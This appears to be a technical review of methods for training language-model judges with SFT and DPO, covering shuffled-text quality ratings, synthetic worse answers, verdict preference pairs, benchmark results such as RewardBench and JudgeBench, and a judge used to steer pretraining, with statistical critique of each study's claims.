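Pokharel and Agrawal also report F1 scores for individual languages. The F1 for a rating of 1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages rated 1 that deserve it, and recall is the share of passages deserving a 1 that the model rates 1. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Averaging the F1 scores for ratings of 1 and 0 gives a single figure.

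On 20 intact and 20 shuffled passages, a judge that always answers 1 has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for that answer, so its F1 is 0.67. It never answers 0, so its F1 for 0 is 0. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.33, and a judge that always answers 0 gets the same average.

After DPO, Aya's F1 was exactly 0.33 in all 20 of its lowest-ranked languages, including Zulu, Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda and Sinhala. The trained judge almost certainly gave every passage in these languages the same rating. A judge could also score 0.33 by doing worse than chance, but this is very unlikely to happen in all 20 languages. Llama had an F1 of 0.33 in Odia and Tamil.

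The published changes by script suggest that Aya was already giving a single answer in Odia and Sinhala before training, since its F1 there did not change. DPO left it that way, as the calculation above predicts for a model that can't tell the texts apart. Llama's F1 in Odia and Tamil fell by 21%, from about 0.42, which suggests that training led it to give a single answer, perhaps because ratings learned in other languages affected its judgements in these two.

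These failures are more likely due mainly to a lack of training than to flexible word order. Aya's developers trained it for Polish but not for the lowest-scoring languages, and its F1 in Polish was 0.97 even though Polish is highly inflected and has fairly free word order. Flexible word order could still explain some of the failures, since a few swaps may leave a highly inflected language readable.

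F1 can also rise when judgement has not improved. On balanced data, a model that picks between two answers at random has an F1 of about 0.5, while one that always gives the same answer has 0.33, although neither can judge quality. In low-resource languages, Aya's average F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.50 with DPO while its Matthews correlation fell. Its answers had become more varied but no more accurate. The claim that MTQ-Eval works in 115 languages is therefore too broad.

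### A lower threshold is not better judgement

A judge can become better at telling good text from bad, or it can become more likely to give one of the answers. The second change moves the judge's threshold, and a developer who counts only one kind of mistake can take it for progress.

In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026) describe a system they built for a shared competition to detect polarising social media posts, using only the English data. They first used SFT to teach Qwen 2.5 7B to fill in a short form for each post, naming the target and marking signs such as vilification, and then give a label of 1 (polarised) or 0. The model missed many polarised posts, so they added a DPO stage.

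To make the pairs, they sampled several completed forms for each training post, using one prompt with arguments for the polarised label and another with arguments against it. They compared the final labels with the annotators'. The pairs were only partly automatic, because people had decided which labels were right. The two responses in a pair differ in their reasons as well as the final digit, so much less cancels in the loss than in MTQ-Eval.

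The test set contained 533 polarised posts and 919 others. The last three columns of this table follow from the published counts of mistakes.

| Training | Polarised posts missed | False alarms | Polarised posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 158 | 137 | 70% | 15% | 0.56 |
| SFT, then DPO on 330 pairs | 132 | 155 | 75% | 17% | 0.58 |
| SFT, then DPO on 721 pairs | 64 | 274 | 88% | 30% | 0.56 |

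Training on 721 pairs instead of 330 made the model flag more posts as polarised, but it didn't get better at distinguishing polarised posts from others. The share it flagged rose by 13 percentage points in both groups. This halved the number of polarised posts it missed, but overall accuracy fell from 80% to 77%.

The two runs differed in filtering as well as in the number of pairs. The 330 pairs were those left after Gupta and colleagues removed duplicates and pairs whose responses differed too much in length, and they attribute the larger set's lower F1 to noise. Training on the pairs shifted the threshold whether or not that explanation is right.

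The ranking used to build pairs cannot explain the shift. It puts correct answers first, false alarms second and misses last, because a missed post can spread unchecked. But false alarms occur only on posts that are not polarised, and misses only on posts that are, so the same post can never produce both. Every pair therefore compares a right label with a wrong one.

The mix of pairs may matter more. In a later experiment with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, 190 of the 260 pairs corrected false alarms and 70 corrected misses. The share of polarised posts that the model detected fell from 83% to 75%. However, changing the mix did not shift the result consistently, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

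A moderator may want a lower threshold for flagging posts, but a developer can set one without preference pairs by applying it to the probability that the model assigns to each label.

### Ratings by native speakers

Pokharel and Agrawal also tested their judges on MELA, a collection of human judgements on whether a sentence is acceptable in its language. This is a better test of whether the models learned more than the signs of shuffling, because the bad sentences contain many kinds of errors. They compared the DPO models with SFT models trained on 20 MELA labels per language, so only the SFT models had been trained on this task.

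Averaged over ten languages, Aya's Matthews correlation was 0.39 after DPO and 0.21 after SFT. Llama's was 0.18 after DPO and 0.17 after SFT, a difference of 0.004 before rounding.

The test had only 20 sentences per language, so the scores vary widely. Llama's score in Arabic was 0.61 after SFT and 0.00 after DPO, while in Spanish it was 0.00 after SFT and 0.42 after DPO. The standard error is a rough estimate of how much chance would typically shift a result if someone repeated the test with other items. As a rule, a difference should be about twice its standard error before we rule out luck. Based on the spread of the ten differences between languages, Aya's gain of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it is right at that threshold.

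Aya's result is the study's best evidence that training on shuffled words improved judgement of other errors. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested the untrained models. Aya might already have scored 0.39 before training, and SFT might have lowered its score. This is a real possibility given how SFT affected Aya on shuffled text.

A score of 0.39 also leaves room for improvement. *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus* (2021) cites an earlier English result of 0.582 for BERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for such judgements. The two scores come from different sentences, so they are only roughly comparable.

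Other work gives reason to test judges on unfamiliar material. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) compared judges in English, Spanish and Basque. The small models they fine-tuned matched proprietary ones on the kind of data used in training. On other data, the small models did worse than larger models without fine-tuning.

### Sentiment and summaries

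*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, 2025) found that a quality filter for 35 languages can help other models by selecting their training data. Pokharel and Agrawal asked whether learning to judge quality helps the model that does the judging.

The first task was to label texts as negative, neutral or positive, with 20 texts in each of 28 languages (560 in all). The second was to summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, with 20 articles in each of 45 languages. G-Eval, a method in which a language model scores text against written criteria, rated the summaries for coherence, consistency with the article and fluency. The table compares the DPO models with models trained with SFT on 20 labelled examples per language for the same task.

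| Task | Model | SFT on the task | DPO on quality ratings | Difference | Rough standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (F1) | Llama | 0.49 | 0.51 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment (F1) | Aya | 0.48 | 0.52 | +0.04 | 0.03 |
| Summaries, low-resource | Llama | 3.11 | 3.14 | +0.03 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Summaries, high-resource | Llama | 3.13 | 3.12 | −0.01 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Summaries, low-resource | Aya | 3.10 | 3.11 | +0.01 | 0.03–0.04 |
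| Summaries, high-resource | Aya | 3.09 | 3.08 | −0.01 | 0.03–0.04 |

The last column is an estimate from the published figures. If a model gets about half of 560 items right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 560}$, or 0.021. For the difference between two models on the same items, the spread of the 28 differences between languages gives a standard error of about 0.02 for Llama and 0.03 for Aya. For the summaries, the estimate uses the researchers' 95% confidence intervals and assumes the two sets of scores are independent.

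None of the differences reaches twice its standard error. Both sentiment scores rose, which is some evidence of improvement, but the two models were tested on the same 560 texts, and the choice of texts could have raised both scores by chance. Results in single languages varied far more than the averages. With Llama, DPO scored 0.23 higher than SFT in Japanese and 0.26 lower in Czech.

Much of Aya's gain in sentiment comes from Croatian, Serbian and Slovak, where DPO led SFT by about 0.3 each. The SFT model's F1 was only 0.16 in Croatian and 0.19 in Serbian. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer would score 0.17, so the SFT model may have been doing little more than that in these two languages. If so, the gain there reflects the SFT model's failure. Aya's average lead depends heavily on the three languages and would be about 0.01 without them, although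 removing the largest gains would lower any average.

The scores don't fully support Pokharel and Agrawal's claim that their models did as well as or better than SFT on all three aspects of the summaries. Aya's score for consistency in high-resource languages, for example, was 3.01 after DPO and 3.07 after SFT. DPO's small lead with Llama in low-resource languages comes entirely from consistency, at 3.18 against 3.10, and each of those scores has a margin of error of about 0.1. The fluency scores are all between 2.97 and 2.99, and G-Eval's original fluency scale stops at 3, so there was probably no room to measure an improvement.

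It is also unclear how far to trust G-Eval's scores in languages that models handle poorly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 studies that used language models as judges in such settings and finds inconsistent results and a tendency to trust the judges too much. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking the judge and the prompt in each language before using them. Pokharel and Agrawal do not report comparing G-Eval's scores with native speakers' ratings.

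Even a clear lead over SFT would not establish transfer, because neither table includes the untrained models. The SFT models had seen only 560 examples for sentiment. If the settings were the same as before, they received 280 updates at a learning rate one hundredth of the one Gupta and colleagues used for SFT. This training may have barely changed the models, or it may have harmed them, as it seems to have done with Aya on shuffled text. In a published Nepali example, the SFT summary ends with the word "Advertisement" twice, while the DPO summary has no such stray text. DPO may have improved the model's writing, but it could just as easily be that SFT taught the model to copy scraps of a web page and that the untrained model would have written a clean summary.

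### Competing explanations and how to separate them

Pokharel and Agrawal suggest that learning to assess text gave the models stronger representations, meaning internal states that capture more about a text, which would help with other kinds of classification. This could explain the gains in sentiment classification, if they are real. The idea is plausible, since a model that is more sensitive to how words fit together might classify sentiment more accurately. But the researchers did not examine the models' internal states, so the only evidence for this explanation is the gains themselves.

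The gain could also come from a shifted threshold. The sentiment prompt opens with almost the same words as the quality prompt, telling the model to act as an impartial judge, and it also asks for a digit in double square brackets. DPO gave the models no direct practice with the brackets, because both responses in a pair contain them, but it did change how readily the models write a 0 or a 1 after such a prompt. In the sentiment task, 0 means negative and 1 means neutral. If a model had been overusing one of these answers, a shift could raise its F1 without improving its understanding of sentiment.

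A model that has learned to rate well-formed text highly might also become more likely to write it, which could improve its summaries. Burkert and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Among the models they tested, skill at translating was only moderately correlated with skill at spotting grammatical errors, and many models that translated competently were near chance at spotting the errors. Letting models reason before answering reliably improved their translations, but it had less effect on their error detection and made some models worse at it. These results don't settle the matter, because two skills can be loosely linked across models and still improve together in training.

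An experiment could decide between these explanations by training three versions of each untrained model on the same passages, one with true ratings, one with reversed ratings and one with random ratings. A model that learns from reversed ratings to give shuffled passages a 1 must distinguish them from intact ones just as well as a model trained on true ratings. Reversed ratings should therefore help with sentiment as much as true ones if the benefit comes from stronger representations, but should do harm if it comes from a preference for well-formed text.

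The sentiment test would need words for its answers instead of digits, so that a habit of writing 0 or 1 could not affect the result. The remaining explanations then predict different changes from the untrained model:

| Explanation | True ratings | Reversed ratings | Random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger representations | Improvement | Improvement | No change |
| A preference for well-formed text | Improvement | Decline | No change |
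| Chance, or harm done by SFT | No change | No change | No change |

The test would also have to be larger. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 in F1 requires a standard error of about 0.007. Judging by the spread in the present results, that would take around 5,000 sentiment items for Llama and 9,000 for Aya, compared with the 560 that Pokharel and Agrawal used. Native speakers would need to rate at least some of the summaries. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs, and it would take little compute because each run is one epoch on only 4,600 pairs.

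## Training judges on deliberately worse answers

Shuffling the words of a text makes it obviously worse, so a judge trained on shuffled text learns mainly about grammar and flow. A general-purpose judge has to detect when one of two fluent answers is wrong, incomplete or irrelevant. To train such a judge without human labels, a developer needs answers that are reliably worse, but not obviously so.

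### Good answers to the wrong question

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) at Meta describe a way to make deliberately worse answers. A model first answers a user's instruction. It then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer is used as the worse response to the original instruction.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the altered instruction asks about a white cotton shirt. An answer that recommends bleach may be clear, polite and right for the shirt, but bleach would ruin the jumper. The judge can't reject this answer for its style and has to check it against the user's original question.

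The two answers form a text pair, but the judge doesn't learn to write either of them. They are material for verdicts, which the researchers collected in repeated rounds:

1. The current judge sees the instruction and both answers in random order. It reasons in writing about which is better and gives a verdict, 15 times in all.
2. The researchers keep one verdict at random from those that pick the expected answer. If there are none, they drop the example.
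3. They train the original model by SFT on the verdicts they kept, with equal numbers for the first and the second answer.
4. The resulting judge produces the verdicts for the next round.

The model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the 20,582 instructions were reasoning questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the answers and the first round of verdicts.

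The check in the second step is weak because a judge that guessed would almost certainly pick the expected answer at least once in 15 tries. The check removes a mislabelled pair only if the judge disagrees with the label every time, so the labels depend mostly on how well the altered instructions work. Asking a model directly for a bad answer worked less well, scoring 80.7 after one round on the benchmark below, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions.

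That benchmark is RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A judge's score is the percentage of pairs in which it picks the better answer.

| Llama-3-70B-Instruct as judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| After one round | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| After five rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
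| Four rounds with human labels instead | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised the best overall score to 88.7. Training on the synthetic pairs worked slightly better than training on 10,000 human annotations from the HelpSteer2 data set, although Llama-3-70B-Instruct had already learned from human preferences.

The gain is large but uneven. All the training instructions were reasoning questions, yet the Reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points, while Chat Hard rose by 25 and Safety by 22. Chat Hard draws heavily on LLMBar, a set of trick comparisons in which the wrong answer often responds to a similar but different instruction. These comparisons closely resemble the training data, which may explain part of the gain. The resemblance can't explain all of it, because one round of training on altered coding instructions lowered Chat Hard to 55.9.

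The Safety gain also seems to depend little on training examples about safety. One round of training on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems raised the Safety score from 69.2 to 79.4. Training to compare answers may simply have corrected some of the untrained model's biases as a judge, but Wang, Kulikov and colleagues did not test this by running a control with reversed labels.

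The judge's gains were smaller when measured against human judgements. Its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and its accuracy on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2 rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

### DPO on written verdicts

The Meta recipe discards every wrong verdict, but DPO can use them as the rejected responses in verdict pairs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce trained three judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters this way in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, first released in 2024. The judges pick the better of two answers, rate a single answer from 1 to 5, or decide whether an answer meets a requirement.

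The researchers built 680,000 pairs of three kinds:

- **Critiques with verdicts (70%).** Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges the same material 20 times, explaining its reasoning each time. A judgement that reaches the known right verdict is the chosen response, and one that reaches a wrong verdict is the rejected response. These pairs teach the judge to reason toward correct verdicts.
- **Verdicts alone (15%).** These are the same judgements without the critique. In a long critique only a few tokens settle the verdict, and DPO can lower its loss by changing the probability of any of the others. Removing the critique puts all the training pressure on the verdict.
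- **Reconstructed answers (15%).** The model sees an instruction and a correct judgement, and has to work out what the judged answer was. The real answer is the chosen response and a weaker model's guess is the rejected one. The aim is to teach the judge what kind of answer earns a given judgement.

The last kind is a text pair, so these judges also had some practice writing answers. The correct verdicts came from existing data sets with human or model labels, so the method still needs annotators.

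The loss adds an SFT term to DPO:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c| + |x|}$$

where $|y_c|$ and $|x|$ are the lengths of the chosen response and the prompt. Like the SFT term in SLiC-HF, the extra term works against likelihood displacement. The researchers considered it safe to imitate the chosen responses because nearly all of them are good.

They then trained versions of the 8B judge with parts of the method removed.

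| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Picking the better answer (%) | Yes-or-no judgements (%) | Ratings (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, without verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, without reconstructed answers | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| SFT and DPO, all three kinds | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

These are averages over 13 benchmarks. SFT alone produced most of the improvement in ratings but little of the improvement in picking the better answer. Adding DPO improved picking the better answer by another 7.7 points. The verdict-only pairs mattered much more than the reconstructed answers. On RewardBench, the 8B judge scored 88.7 and the 70B judge 92.7, while a later version of Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator scored 90.0.

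The training also made it easier to learn a new kind of judgement. The researchers trained both the 8B judge and the original Llama model on 12,500 pairs about whether answers are faithful to a source document. The judge then scored 55.6% on a benchmark of such comparisons, while the original model scored 45.2%.

There is less evidence that the judge became a better writer. The researchers had the 70B judge rewrite weak answers, then trained a smaller model with DPO to prefer the rewritten versions. That model won 44.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while a model trained on the untuned Llama model's rewrites won 43.6%. The 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

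Other developers obtain wrong verdicts for training in different ways. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) presents Con-J, a judge that learns from its own right and wrong judgements. In *Think-J* (2025), a second model writes a deliberately wrong line of reasoning whenever the judge gets a case right. *FairJudge* (2026) always labels a stronger judge's output as better than a weaker one's, much as Geng and colleagues labelled answers by model size, so some of the judgements it labels as better may be wrong.

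### Judges in 2025

By mid-2025 small judges were scoring above 90 on RewardBench, and the benchmark had become a poor guide to general skill. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also tested their judge, CompassJudger-2, and its rivals on JudgeBench, which pairs an objectively correct answer with a wrong one on questions from sources such as the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
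|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general model) | 79.7 | 23.2 |
| Con-J, 7B | 87.1 | 38.1 |
| RISE-Judge, 7B | 88.2 | 40.5 |
| CompassJudger-2, 7B | 91.0 | 63.1 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | 93.3 | 50.7 |
| CompassJudger-2, 32B | 92.6 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (general model) | 84.7 | 66.0 |

Skywork-Critic has the highest RewardBench score in the table, but on JudgeBench it scores 12 points lower than a judge a tenth of its size. Qwen3-235B, a general model with no special training as a judge, does best on JudgeBench despite a modest RewardBench score. Deciding which of two answers is right often requires knowing the subject, and training on verdicts adds little of that knowledge.

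CompassJudger-2 learned from verdicts that matched known labels. It imitates the reasoning by SFT, and at the position of the verdict it incurs a penalty unless the right verdict leads the wrong one by a set margin:

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log p_{\text{right}} + \log p_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin, and the two probabilities are for the right and wrong verdicts after the same reasoning. The training data included judgements of answers to MMLU, the test on which MMLU-Pro is based, so some of the lead on JudgeBench may come from familiar questions.

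Zhang and colleagues also compared the 7B judge's other abilities with those of the general model it was trained from. Scores rose from 47.9 to 53.5 on ArenaHard, in which a judge grades a model's answers to difficult requests, and from 34.9 to 39.4 on GPQA Diamond, a science test, but fell from 55.4 to 52.6 on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA gain amounts to nine questions. More importantly, the developers had mixed ordinary instruction data into the training to protect general skills, and that data alone could have produced the gains.

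*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), which introduced RISE-Judge, reports that training by SFT and then DPO improved the model's general abilities. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 7B version scored 44.2 on following instructions, against 73.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two results may be compatible, since RISE-Judge may have started from a different version of Qwen 2.5.

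### The claim that judges are only classifiers

Uneven results like these fit an earlier criticism by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), who argued in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. Such a judge learns to sort one kind of input into a few categories and loses the general ability to follow instructions about what to assess.

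They tested four open judges with 7 or 13 billion parameters, all of which had learned by imitating verdicts. On their own test data the judges came close to GPT-4 or surpassed it, but other conditions exposed several weaknesses:

- **A different format.** Prometheus, trained to score one answer at a time, was right in only 25% of cases when asked to choose between two. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%.
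- **Attractive wrong answers.** On LLMBar's trick comparisons the judges were right 17% to 47% of the time, worse than a coin toss. GPT-4 managed 64% to 77%.
- **A different instruction.** Telling a judge to assess only factual accuracy or toxicity barely changed its performance, so it was probably ignoring the instruction.

To test the explanation directly, Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa on the same data as the judges. DeBERTa is a classifier about a twentieth of their size and cannot write text. On one judge's test set, it was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a 7B language model. The two models agreed with each other far more than either agreed with GPT-4.

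This is good evidence that success on familiar data doesn't require a general understanding of quality. It doesn't prove that the larger model lacks one, since two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. The failures in new conditions are stronger evidence that it does, but each judge was trained on a narrow set of prompts, and broader or better training might prevent those failures.

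### Newer answers and unseen questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how judges perform when new models write the answers and when users ask new questions.

The answer-writing models fall into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, models in the older group solved 17% to 26% and those in the newer group solved 42% to 50%. The two groups' release dates overlap slightly, so the comparison is more about strength than age.

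Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer by the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a model's style. The older and newer sets used the same questions. For the other comparison, the researchers tested judges on new answers to questions from the training data and on answers to questions the judges had never seen.

GPT-4o generated several verdicts with reasoning for each training pair, and the researchers used the known solutions to identify the correct ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on about 70,000 examples in three ways: SFT on correct verdicts, DPO on correct and incorrect verdicts, and both losses together. No judge was trained on its own answers. A judgement counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

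This table shows the DPO results on unseen mathematics questions. The "continued" column shows results for a judge trained on older answers and then for one more epoch on newer ones.

| Judge | Answers judged | Untrained | Trained on older answers | Continued on newer answers | Trained only on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older | 30.8 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| | Newer | 27.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
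| Ministral-8B | Older | 33.8 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| | Newer | 29.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Older | 40.8 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| | Newer | 38.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 5.5 points for Llama, 1.6 for Ministral and 3.2 for Mistral. The untrained models also did worse on newer answers, by 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points respectively, so those answers are harder to judge. This weakens Singh and colleagues' conclusion that judges struggle to keep up with new models.

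A fairer measure is how much of the benefit of training carried over to newer answers. Training on older answers improved Mistral's score by 27.8 points on older answers and 27.3 on newer ones. Ministral gained 22.6 and 25.7, and Llama 8.6 and 6.2. Most of what the judges learned therefore transferred to answers by stronger models. Judges trained on newer answers were still 4.3 to 7.0 points better at judging them.

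The next table gives the range of changes across the three judges for each training method, in percentage points.

| Change in accuracy on mathematics | SFT | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on older answers: newer answers compared with older | −4.1 to −0.9 | −5.5 to −1.6 | −6.2 to −3.2 |
| Newer answers: effect of training on newer instead of older | +0.3 to +2.0 | +4.3 to +7.0 | +4.0 to +7.6 |
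| Older answers: effect of training on newer instead of older | −3.3 to −1.6 | −2.3 to +0.7 | −2.9 to +2.1 |
| Unseen questions compared with seen ones | −4.7 to +0.6 | −9.4 to −2.8 | −10.2 to −4.7 |

With about 2,500 pairs in each test, chance typically shifts a score by about one point, so the smallest changes could be noise. The scores of judges trained with SFT often fell least on unseen questions, but mainly because these judges had learned less in training. On unseen questions with older answers, Mistral scored 47.5 after SFT and 68.6 after DPO. Llama, however, scored lower after DPO alone (39.4) than after SFT (46.1), and highest after both (58.5).

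Training caused the lower score on unseen questions. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets of questions, with differences of at most 1.7 points, whereas Mistral trained by DPO on newer answers scored 79.1 on seen questions and 69.7 on unseen ones. The judge may have memorised solutions to the training problems, which would help it check any new answer to them. The untrained model scored only 38.0, so roughly three-quarters of the gain still carried over to unseen questions.

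Continued training recovered less than the paper suggests. Singh and colleagues write that it largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch, citing figures close to zero for two judges, but according to their accuracy scores, those figures are the gains from continued training. It raised accuracy on newer answers by 3.3 points for Llama, 0 for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral, while training only on newer answers raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The continued runs used a high beta of 1.0, and lowering it to 0.1 helped Llama a little but made the other two worse.

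On MMLU-Pro, the researchers trained only the two Mistral-family judges, and the drops in accuracy were smaller. After DPO on older answers, the two judges were 1.0 and 0.7 points less accurate on newer answers than on older ones, and 2.7 and 3.6 points less accurate on unseen questions than on seen ones.

### How far the later results answer the criticism

The later judges overcome some of the failures that Huang and colleagues found. The Salesforce judges handle three formats, and their accuracy varied little when the researchers reworded the instructions. Meta's judge improved most on the category that contains LLMBar's trick comparisons. CompassJudger-2 kept its ability to follow instructions, scoring 74.5 after training compared with 73.2 before. Narrow training data seems to have caused much of the original problem, and fine-tuning alone doesn't have to cause it.

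The shelf-life study addresses a smaller part of the criticism by showing that judges don't merely memorise their training examples. But its tests kept the same prompt, subject and standard of correctness, so a classifier for mathematical errors could pass them. Scores on RewardBench and JudgeBench differ widely, which shows that a judge can look excellent on one kind of comparison and mediocre on another.

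Repeating Huang and colleagues' comparison on newer judges would be more decisive. If a small classifier trained on the same 680,000 pairs matched the Salesforce judges on unfamiliar subjects and criteria, the criticism would still apply. If it matched them only on familiar material, the judges would have learned something more general than the classifier did.

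## Using a judge trained on corrupted text to steer pretraining

A judge can be useful even if it never becomes a better writer, because its verdicts can train another model. In *Self-Improving Pretraining*, Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2026) at Meta taught an 8-billion-parameter judge to tell real text from corrupted text, then used its verdicts to train a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model.

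Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict good and bad text alike, so it learns to continue a toxic or careless web page in the same style. Tan and colleagues instead had the model write the next 128 tokens of a document, about a short paragraph, and trained it on the judge's assessment of that text.

### Learning from corrupted continuations

The judge's training data came from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books, code and articles. The researchers split each passage into a context and its true continuation, then prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to add factual errors or unsafe content to the continuation while staying close to the original. For example, if a passage about Apollo 11 continues with the landing in July 1969, the corrupted version might move it to 1971. The true continuation always counts as the better one. Each pair appears in both orders, so the judge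 can't succeed by favouring one position.

This damage is subtler than Pokharel and Agrawal's shuffled words because the corrupted text is still fluent. An easier way to make pairs is to use a continuation from a different document as the worse text. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) cites a study that trained a text reward model on such pairs without labels. Those pairs mainly test whether a continuation fits its context, while the corruptions also test whether its facts are right.

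Untrained models were poor at spotting the corruptions. Across seven sources of text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the true continuation 45% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did so 66% to 85% of the time, even though it had written the corruptions. Models trained to reason at length did little better than ordinary ones of the same size.

Tan and colleagues traced the errors to the models preferring continuations that feel complete over those that fit the context, even though the judging prompt included an instruction to ignore incompleteness. The true continuation stops after a fixed number of tokens, often mid-sentence, and a model asked to alter it may have written a neater ending.

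The researchers trained the judge using reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on 75,432 examples and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. It also learned to classify passages as safe or unsafe from 3,192 examples that the 70B model had labelled. After 500 steps, it was correct on more than 90% of held-out examples in both tasks.

That accuracy was measured only on corruptions made by one model with one prompt. If the corrupted versions do look more finished, the judge could score well by picking whichever text breaks off, the reverse of its earlier tendency. Tan and colleagues do not report testing the judge on other kinds of errors.

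### How verdicts become updates

In the main experiments, each update to the smaller model took four steps:

1. The model reads a context and writes up to 16 continuations.
2. In some runs, the true continuation or a rewritten version of it joins them.
3. The judge compares every pair of candidates, and each candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Safety runs add a separate safety score.
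4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, and DPO updates the model.

Suppose the true continuation beats two continuations by the model, A and B, and A beats B. The scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the model learns to prefer the true continuation to B. If A later beats both others, the model learns from its own best attempt instead.

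Researchers call this online DPO because the model keeps writing new candidates as it trains. Tan and colleagues chose it over GRPO because DPO can also learn from text that the model did not write. Unlike the judge, which learned from verdicts, the smaller model learns from text pairs.

Early in training the model writes badly, and the true or rewritten continuation usually scores highest. As the model improves, its own continuations score highest more often. Runs that began with random weights used a simpler rule, in which the model learns to imitate only the highest-scoring candidate.

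The method is slow because the judge compares every pair among the 16 continuations and the true one. That makes 136 pairs for each context, and the judge evaluates each pair several times.

### Effects on the trained model

Most runs continued pretraining an existing 1.4B Llama model for 2,000 steps. In the table, writing quality is the percentage of comparisons the new model won against the starting model. The last column is the average score on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

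| Training of the 1.4B model | Judge used in training | Writing quality | Factuality | Safety | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0 | 42.3 | 76.9 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary, on SlimPajama | – | 49.0 | 44.0 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary, on RedPajama | – | 54.5 | 40.8 | 75.5 | 47.9 |
| For quality, 8 continuations | Trained 8B | 72.1 | – | – | 49.6 |
| For safety and quality | Trained 8B | 73.6 | 38.0 | 91.1 | 49.1 |
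| For quality, 8 continuations | gpt-oss-120b | 84.3 | – | – | 51.1 |
| For quality, 16 continuations | gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 43.6 | 84.9 | 50.8 |
| For factuality and quality | gpt-oss-120b | 84.0 | 57.6 | 85.1 | 50.5 |

RedPajama is a larger, less filtered collection, from which the researchers selected unsafe documents for the safety runs. The other judged runs used SlimPajama.

The paper's best-known result, a win rate of 86.3%, came from a run in which gpt-oss-120b judged the continuations, instead of the much smaller judge trained on corrupted text. gpt-oss-120b was given a prompt and no further training. With 8 continuations per context, the win rate was 72.1% with the judge trained on corrupted text and 84.3% with gpt-oss-120b.

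On the standard tests, which have fixed answers, training for quality with the 8B judge gave an average score of 49.6, compared with 46.8 for ordinary training on the same collection. All eight scores were higher than the starting model's, though the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, was still close to what guessing would give.

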